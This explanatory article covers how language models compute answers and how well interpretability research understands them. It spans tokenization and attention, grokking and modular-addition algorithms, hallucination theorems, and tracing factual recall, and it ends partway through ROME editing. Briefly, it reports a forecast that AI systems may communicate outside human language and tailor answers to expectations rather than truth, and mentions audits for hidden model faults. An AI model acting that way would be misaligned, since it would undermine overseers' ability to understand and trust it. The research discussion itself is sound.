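# How well the inner workings of language models are understood, and whether their answers can be trusted

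## What is the dispute about, and how does a language model produce an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about medicine, law, homework and nearly everything else. Developers set up a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on an enormous body of text, so no programmer wrote the rules behind the answers. The trained model can answer questions that nobody prepared it for. Researchers, companies and their critics disagree about how well anyone understands how it produces its answers, and about whether people need to understand this before they rely on it.

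When asked which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, the language models of late 2024 wrongly answered 9.11. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page co-written by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how Transluce, an independent research lab, traced the mistake in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The lab had already recorded which words and sentences produced the highest number at each place inside the model where a number appears while it runs, and had trained a second AI to summarize those records in English. On the 9.11 question, some of the strongest activity was at places associated with the September 11 attacks, dates in general and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the lab removed the date and verse activity, the model answered correctly.

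Meta put all of this model's weights online (the weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets). Someone could know every weight, and how Meta trained the model, and might still have no idea that Bible verses influenced the answer. That influence is part of the mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that causes a given output. Transluce found only a small part of the mechanism. The lab identified an influence that pushed the model toward the wrong answer, but did not explain how the model compares two decimals when it gets them right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, and also remarked that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

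How much the gap matters depends on what people do with the answer. In this dispute, an oracle is a source whose answers people accept without checking. The word describes how people use a source, so the same model can be an oracle for one person and not for another. A student who copies "9.11" onto an exam sheet is using the model as an oracle. If the student instead subtracts 9.9 from 9.11, gets a negative number and rejects the answer, they have checked it, and that check works whatever happened inside the model. The term already appears in the philosophy of science. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), a paper in *Nature*, lists "Oracle" among four visions of AI's role in research and warns of a phase in which scientists "produce more but understand less".

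### From question to answer, step by step

Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient model for tracing the steps that produce an answer, because Meta has published its dimensions. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models have used since.

A small program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a short string of digits, and Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The tokenizer cuts 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". The model receives these three tokens instead of a single quantity, so it has to work from them when comparing 9.11 with another number.

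The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers (a vector), in a table. Training sets the numbers in the table, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. The model keeps one vector for each position in the text and passes them all through 32 layers.

A layer doesn't replace the vectors. It computes something from them and adds the result on. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and it works as a shared workspace: early layers write into it, later layers read what is there and write more. Each layer makes two additions, first from an attention sublayer and then from a feed-forward sublayer, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ changes like this:

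$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

Attention moves information from one position to another. Each of Llama's layers has 32 attention heads that work side by side. A head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by one matrix of weights to get a query $q_i$, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two more matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of its value that the head brings over:

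$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, 128 in Llama. The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, so $h_i$ is a weighted average of values from the text so far. The model also adjusts queries and keys according to their positions, because without this it could hardly distinguish "9.9 or 9.11" from "9.11 or 9.9". A final matrix turns the outputs of the heads back into 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. A head at the end of the question can therefore take information from both the word "bigger" and the digits.

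The feed-forward sublayer works on each position by itself. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector to a longer one (14,336 numbers in Llama), $f$ is a simple function that holds negative numbers at or near zero, and $W_{\text{out}}$ shrinks the result back. Each of the 14,336 units in the middle is a neuron, and the number it produces on a given text is its activation. (Llama's own version adds a multiplication between two such expansions.) Over 32 layers that comes to about 459,000 neurons.

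After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Whoever runs the model can set the temperature $\tau$. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The surrounding software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is why the same question can get different answers from identical weights. The software adds the token to the text and runs the whole computation again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and every round after the first uses text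 that the model produced in earlier rounds.

### How the numbers get their values

Training begins with random weights, and in the first stage, pretraining, the task is to predict the next token of existing text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the quantity to make small is the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

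If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. It adds about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01, so the loss increases most when the model thought the actual token was very unlikely. A separate algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts the weight in that direction. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that this process repeats trillions of times. Researchers choose the text and the algorithm and start the process. The magazine compares their involvement after that to a gardener watching a tomato plant.

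A pretrained model continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example conversations. Then they have it produce answers and reward the better ones, as judged by human ratings, by a second model trained to predict such ratings, or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the result. The "Instruct" in the name of Transluce's test model means that it has been through post-training. This stage mostly adjusts the weights set in pretraining, and it doesn't add a separate set of rules for good answers that someone could read.

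### Two meanings of "black box"

The developers of a model know its architecture, meaning every operation described above and the order in which they run. They also know the training objective and the data, though the public often doesn't. Meta, for example, has said that it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens but hasn't listed the documents. Developers can read every weight and record every activation, but by their own account they can't get from there to an explanation of the model's behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, while the mechanisms emerge from these and "our understanding of them is poor". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that the company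 designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that come out.

A person can have every number inside a language model and still be unable to explain its answers. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the data are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. Running the model produces the response but doesn't explain why the model gave it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what each number in the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it, because they had put each number there for a reason.

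"Black box" therefore has two meanings, and much of the argument comes from confusing them. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how modern AIs work, and later showed the answer that they are black boxes and nobody does. James Henry, a self-described armchair researcher who was there, objects in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that this confuses "we cannot look inside" with "we have not finished understanding what we see". The first is true for a customer who can only send text to a model over the internet and get text back, but not for anyone who has the model's weights.

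Henry's distinction is right, but his comparison with biology is less reassuring than he finds it. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, since the 1980s, and still argue about what the wiring does. Henry concludes that incomplete understanding is normal in a young field. But the worm also shows that researchers can have full access to a network far smaller than Llama for decades without fully understanding it. Language model researchers do have an advantage over most biologists, because they can change any weight or activation and run the model again, as in the Transluce demonstration.

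### Who has said what since 2023

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that unnamed "recent advancements" had resolved the black-box issue. Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the statement. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim at a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He wrote in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023) that recent advances "have now solved this problem", but did not name them.

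Casado made this claim while defending open-source AI. He argued that thousands of people pore over open code and find its flaws, which works because people can read code. Outsiders can run tests on a model whose weights are public, but they can't check the weights themselves for flaws unless somebody knows what the weights do. Without the claim, this part of the case for open models is much weaker.

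Neel Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find and test the mechanisms inside trained networks. When pressed, Casado later conceded that the claim wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread what he signed. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* found no evidence that the firm or any signatory went back to either government to correct the claim.

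By contrast, people who build or study the models have fairly consistently said that the models are not well understood. In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate" to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in Geneva the same year that "We certainly have not solved interpretability", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in 2025. In his essay, Amodei called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

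None of these people is neutral. Andreessen Horowitz was arguing against regulation of an industry it invests in, Yudkowsky thinks the industry may end in catastrophe, and Amodei says Anthropic hopes to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. But Gao and Altman were admitting a weakness in their own company's product, and Casado and Carmack withdrew a claim that had suited them. Those statements are enough to establish that the problem was not solved in 2023.

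People agree much less on how far along the work is. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years of his essay, and he gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Yudkowsky and his co-author guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. That hundredfold range suggests that people have few ways to measure progress.

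In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, who think the gap is growing. 刘 (2026), in *《科学》杂志刊发社论称：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, sets out their reasons. AI systems increasingly design and tune other AI systems, in high-dimensional spaces where human intuition fails. They also exchange more and more messages with one another, which may drift away from human language and reasoning. Meanwhile they gather so much data on human behaviour that they can model people better than people can model them. Horvitz and West warn that answers may come to fit what people expect more than what is true, and anybody using a model as an oracle would struggle to notice. The editorial is an opinion piece and mostly a forecast,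 and Horvitz and West do think AI can be kept within human understanding.

By September 2026, every frontier AI company had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that month that auditing models for hidden faults was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. The companies don't deny the gap in understanding, but they argue that nobody needs to understand a technology fully to tame or trust it, as Axios reported in 2025.

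## What does knowing how a model was trained tell us about its answers?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word. People often say that this is all a model does, and use that to argue that it can't know anything and that its answers deserve no trust. Those conclusions follow only if the training task determines what goes on inside the trained model.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that a prompt to a language model is really a question about which words tend to come next in the kind of text that people publish. When someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model adds "Neil Armstrong". It completes a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring's destruction in the same way, although Armstrong was real and Frodo wasn't. Post-training changes the question slightly, to which likely words human raters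 would approve of. Shanahan limits the argument to the model by itself. He finds talk of "beliefs" less misleading for a larger system that looks things up and corrects itself.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that we can learn little about how a model works from its training objective. The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so two models that output the same probabilities on the training text have the same loss, even if one looks up memorised phrases and the other does arithmetic. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The two models may give different answers on text outside the training set. Beckmann and Queloz add that one model can contain memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and general methods.

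In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) offer a quick test. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. Since 11 is the likeliest continuation of "8 + 3 =" alone, they conclude that models do more than produce the likeliest next token. But 12 is the likeliest continuation of the whole prompt, so the test refutes only a crude version of the claim that models just predict the next token. To predict 12, the model has to get from the examples to the rule "add the numbers, then add one", and saying that it "predicts the next word" doesn't explain how it does that.

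Shanahan accepts that training might produce sophisticated mechanisms, and thinks people could fully trust a bare model's reasoning only after reverse-engineering it. He also holds that no such mechanism could be sensitive to truth, since the model has only text to go on. This isn't obvious, because much of that text comes from people reporting what is true, so a mechanism that tracked truth might well improve the model's predictions. We would have to look inside a model to find out whether it has one.

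### One task, several algorithms

Very small networks are useful for studying underdetermination because researchers can train hundreds of them and examine how each one works. A popular task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

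The network first memorised the training pairs, soon getting all of them right while doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The general method had been forming gradually before the jump. Someone who checked only the training pairs would have seen perfect answers before and after it, and could not have told whether the network was recalling memorised answers or using the general method.

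Nanda and colleagues found the method by studying the weights and activations. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, as a clock does, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

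On a 12-hour clock each hour spans 30°, so 10 is at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1.

The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$. The right answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, come close at 0.87. Adding circles with different spacing widens the gap. On a circle with 150° between consecutive hours, 12 and 2 score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1. The 113-hour network used five circles. It did no better than chance when the researchers deleted the signals for those five. When they instead deleted the other 95% of possible signals,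 it did slightly better than it had with all of them.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock. They reported that some used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza, and they named the trigonometric method the Clock. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 12 + 1 and 5 + 8 all equal 1. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 15° and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, so all three fall on one line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum fall on a different line, so the network can get the answer from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the midpoint.

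The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy for a feed-forward layer, but its scores have an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The signal therefore weakens as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The right answer scores 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and the signal disappears. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in a network with its attention fixed at a constant value. When they cut the network down to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The algorithm they found depended on the strength of the attention and the width of the network. In about two thirds of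 the one-layer networks that got every unseen pair right, the numbers didn't form clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe them as two versions of one strategy, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the network picks the candidate that fits all the circles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined whole groups of neurons together in the same networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the network labelled a Clock, they found the same flat disc of midpoints as in the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible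 in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

If they are right, small networks vary less than Zhong and colleagues thought, so findings from one network are more likely to carry over to another. But we still can't infer how a network works from the task it was trained on. All of these researchers knew the task, the data and the architecture completely, and they still disagreed for nearly three years about how a one-layer network adds two numbers. Explaining multiplication took even longer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had missed the pattern because they analysed the network with a tool that suits addition.

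### Why models make things up

Knowing how a model was trained is more useful for predicting its errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a pretrained model will produce some plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote this preprint. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

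The proof compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. For birthdays, it divides all plausible statements of people's birthdays into a set $V$ of valid ones and a much larger set $E$ of errors. The model's error rate, $\hat p(E)$, is the probability that it writes a statement from $E$. The judging task uses a mix of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half random errors. The model's own probabilities can serve as the test, which accepts a statement if its probability is above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise.

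Sometimes this marker accepts an error. The model writes each accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$, so if the marker accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes errors at least a tenth of the time. The marker may also reject valid statements. Suppose these make up a tenth of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of what it writes will also be statements that the marker rejects. Few of those can be valid, because valid statements are scarce and each rejected one has a tiny probability, so nearly all of them are errors. Adding the two contributions gives

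$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{mark}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{mark}}$ is the share of the pile that the marker gets wrong. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half the pile. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the share of the training distribution and the share of the model's own output that lie above the threshold. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because as long as it isn't zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

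Birthdays follow no pattern, so a marker can only guess about people who are missing from the training data. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of further statements would concern people who don't appear at all. With $s$ for the share seen once, $N$ for the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to question $c$, the bound is

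$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. Take 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear once. Then $s$ is 0.20. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A well-calibrated model will therefore get at least 18% or so of birthday questions wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be worthless. The people who appear once serve only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may well have memorised their birthdays.

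Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When they deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases, as expected from the $\delta$ term.

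Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that is 10% sure does better on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, and should abstain.

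The researchers also had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered the score. With the scoring rule stated in the question, it raised the score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. These results support the claim that current grading discourages a useful fix. They don't show that grading is why hallucination persists, because nobody trained one model under each grading system and compared them.

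The theorem covers only pretrained models, while most people use models that have also been post-trained. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything it couldn't look up or calculate, though it would be badly calibrated by their definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations alongside theirs. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible input, which is too general to explain why models get birthdays wrong. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. If that matters much, models will continue to hallucinate even after the tests are reformed.

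Kalai and Vempala's bound depends heavily on the assumption that the facts have no pattern, which in their version means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), if unseen facts can differ in probability, the bound's error term grows in proportion to the amount of training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that under the original assumptions a model could almost never discover anything, since a discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. In science, some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. If a model draws on a group of plausible statements that each have a 20% chance of being true, it will produce one discovery for every four falsehoods.

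### Tracing an answer to its sources

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested this by changing the training data. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the data. Models trained on more of these facts found more correct results that were too recent for them to have seen. Retraining on changed data gives good evidence of cause, but doing so for each document behind each answer would be far too expensive.

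Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The question is how much the probability of an answer would change if a document $z$ counted slightly more in training. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{answer})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)$$

The factor on the right gives the direction in which $z$ pushes the weights, $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, and the factor on the left converts the shift in weights into a change in the answer's probability. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the answer, not just words. But a document's influence fell to nearly zero if its key phrases came in the reverse order.

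In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate which training documents most affected a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer and were largely different for each question. For mathematical questions, they seldom contained the answer. The same documents influenced many problems of one type, and often showed how to carry out the procedure, for instance as a formula or code. These estimates come from a sample of the training data, but they suggest that a model can use a method from its training data to work out an answer that was not there.

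OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and, within seconds, finds the parts that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens of training text. It can do this because the institute publishes its training data. A match helps a reader check a claim, but it doesn't show that the matching training text caused the answer. The tool also misses any source that the model has paraphrased.

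Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction between answers a model gives at once and those it reasons towards in writing. A model asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true will immediately answer yes. Evans doubts that it has evaluated the proof. He thinks the answer comes from what people wrote in relevant documents, with more weight on the kinds of source that led to truthful answers in post-training. The model may be able to give arguments for the answer afterwards, but those arguments didn't produce it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the steps are more likely to affect the answer, though they don't always.

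Evans doesn't think this makes the model a parrot, because combining many people's answers can be more accurate than copying one of them, as it is with forecasts. He calls his account speculative and says it can't be complete, since models answer new arithmetic questions without writing out any steps. But it implies that a model's immediate answer is often only as good as the written record, and that if most relevant sources share a mistake, the model will probably repeat it.

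### Kinds of error, and particular errors

We can predict several kinds of error from how a model was trained. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but that no amount of computing can work out a pet's birthday from patterns. By the same reasoning, models should rarely make up a country's capital, since capitals appear often in the training text. Other mistakes occur because models receive text in chunks called tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which receives "DEEPSEEK" in chunks such as "EEP", counted 2 or 3 Ds in the word in ten trials, when there is one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

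Models can also get a question wrong because it resembles a famous one. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, call this overshadowing. They argue that people have written the standard answer so often that models give it even after a small change to the question has made it nonsense. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show. About a year later, models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to new human writing about the altered puzzle or to fixes by developers, not to better reasoning. They expect the same to happen with a new variant of their own. This makes their account hard to refute, since they can attribute any success on a published puzzle to new text. The account fits less well with results that nobody had written down. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention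 that, while they were working on their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations that blows up in finite time.

Predicting a particular answer is much harder. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The theorem makes wrong dates unsurprising for someone whose birthday rarely appears in print, but nobody could have derived those three dates from it. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday can learn from the theorem roughly how often such answers are wrong, but not whether this one is. That depends on what the training text contained about that person and on what the network does when it processes the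 name.

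## How does a model recall a particular fact?

Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Llama 3.1 8B answers "German". Researchers divide a fact like this into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). The attribute isn't in the prompt, so within its 32 layers the model has to combine the pieces of the name, retrieve "German" from its weights and bring it to the last position, the word "is". The vector at that position determines the next token, but it starts out with no information about Merkel.

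### Activation patching

Most of what researchers know about these steps comes from activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. For the Merkel prompt, a researcher runs the model and saves the vector at every position and layer. They also run it on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which produces "English". They then repeat the Gates run, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the one saved from the Merkel run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes to "German", that vector carried information that the later layers use to produce the answer. Repeating this for every position and layer shows which vectors affect the answer. Reading the vectors alone wouldn't show this, because a vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

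Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this that they called causal tracing. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Instead of swapping in another name, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer, and then restored one clean vector $h$ at a time. Writing $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the normal run, $P_*$ for its probability with the noisy name and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability after the restoration, they measured

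$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the final layers also had a large effect, which was expected, unlike the strong effect at the name. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of the two kinds of sublayer separately, the feed-forward sublayers recovered up to 6.6 points at the name and attention only 1.6.

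From this they proposed that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of the network store facts. For example, these sublayers would take in a vector that encodes Angela Merkel and output memorised properties of her, which attention in later layers would copy to the last position. They also guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

### The three-stage account

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last position in the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their method, attention knockout, stops the last position from receiving information from chosen earlier positions across a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers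 lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. On the Merkel prompt, this would mean that the last position first receives the information that the answer should be a mother tongue, and only later the information it needs about Merkel.

To see what the name's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it had come from the last layer and converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". Nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward sublayers early in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it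 by less than 30%. So the early feed-forward sublayers give the name's vector a wide range of information about the subject, most of it irrelevant to the prompt.

Attention then picks out the requested attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention sublayer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the eventual answer. The same token ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent item. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked the name to the answer. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in attention as well as in the feed-forward sublayers, where Meng and colleagues had placed it. Geva and colleagues caution that converting intermediate vectors into tokens is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

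A name usually spans several tokens, and "Jordan" alone doesn't identify a basketball player. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2023) found that in Pythia 2.8B, another open model, the first two attention layers copy the first name onto the position of the surname. This copying is part of the first of three stages that researchers now describe, in which early attention merges the name's tokens at the last one. Early feed-forward sublayers then load attributes onto that token, and later attention reads out the requested attribute at the end of the prompt. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents much the same sequence as the standard account.

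In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several mechanisms contribute independently to the answer in the last stage, and that their contributions add up. Some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt is about something else. On the Merkel prompt, one head might raise the scores of "German" and "Berlin" because both go with Merkel, and another might raise the scores of languages in general. "German" would then have the highest score because both heads raise it.

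### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their idea about storage by trying to change facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward sublayer, $W_{\text{out}}$, as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key $k$, and multiplying this key by the matrix retrieves a value $v$. To make the model say that Merkel's mother tongue is French, ROME needs a key for Merkel and a new value.

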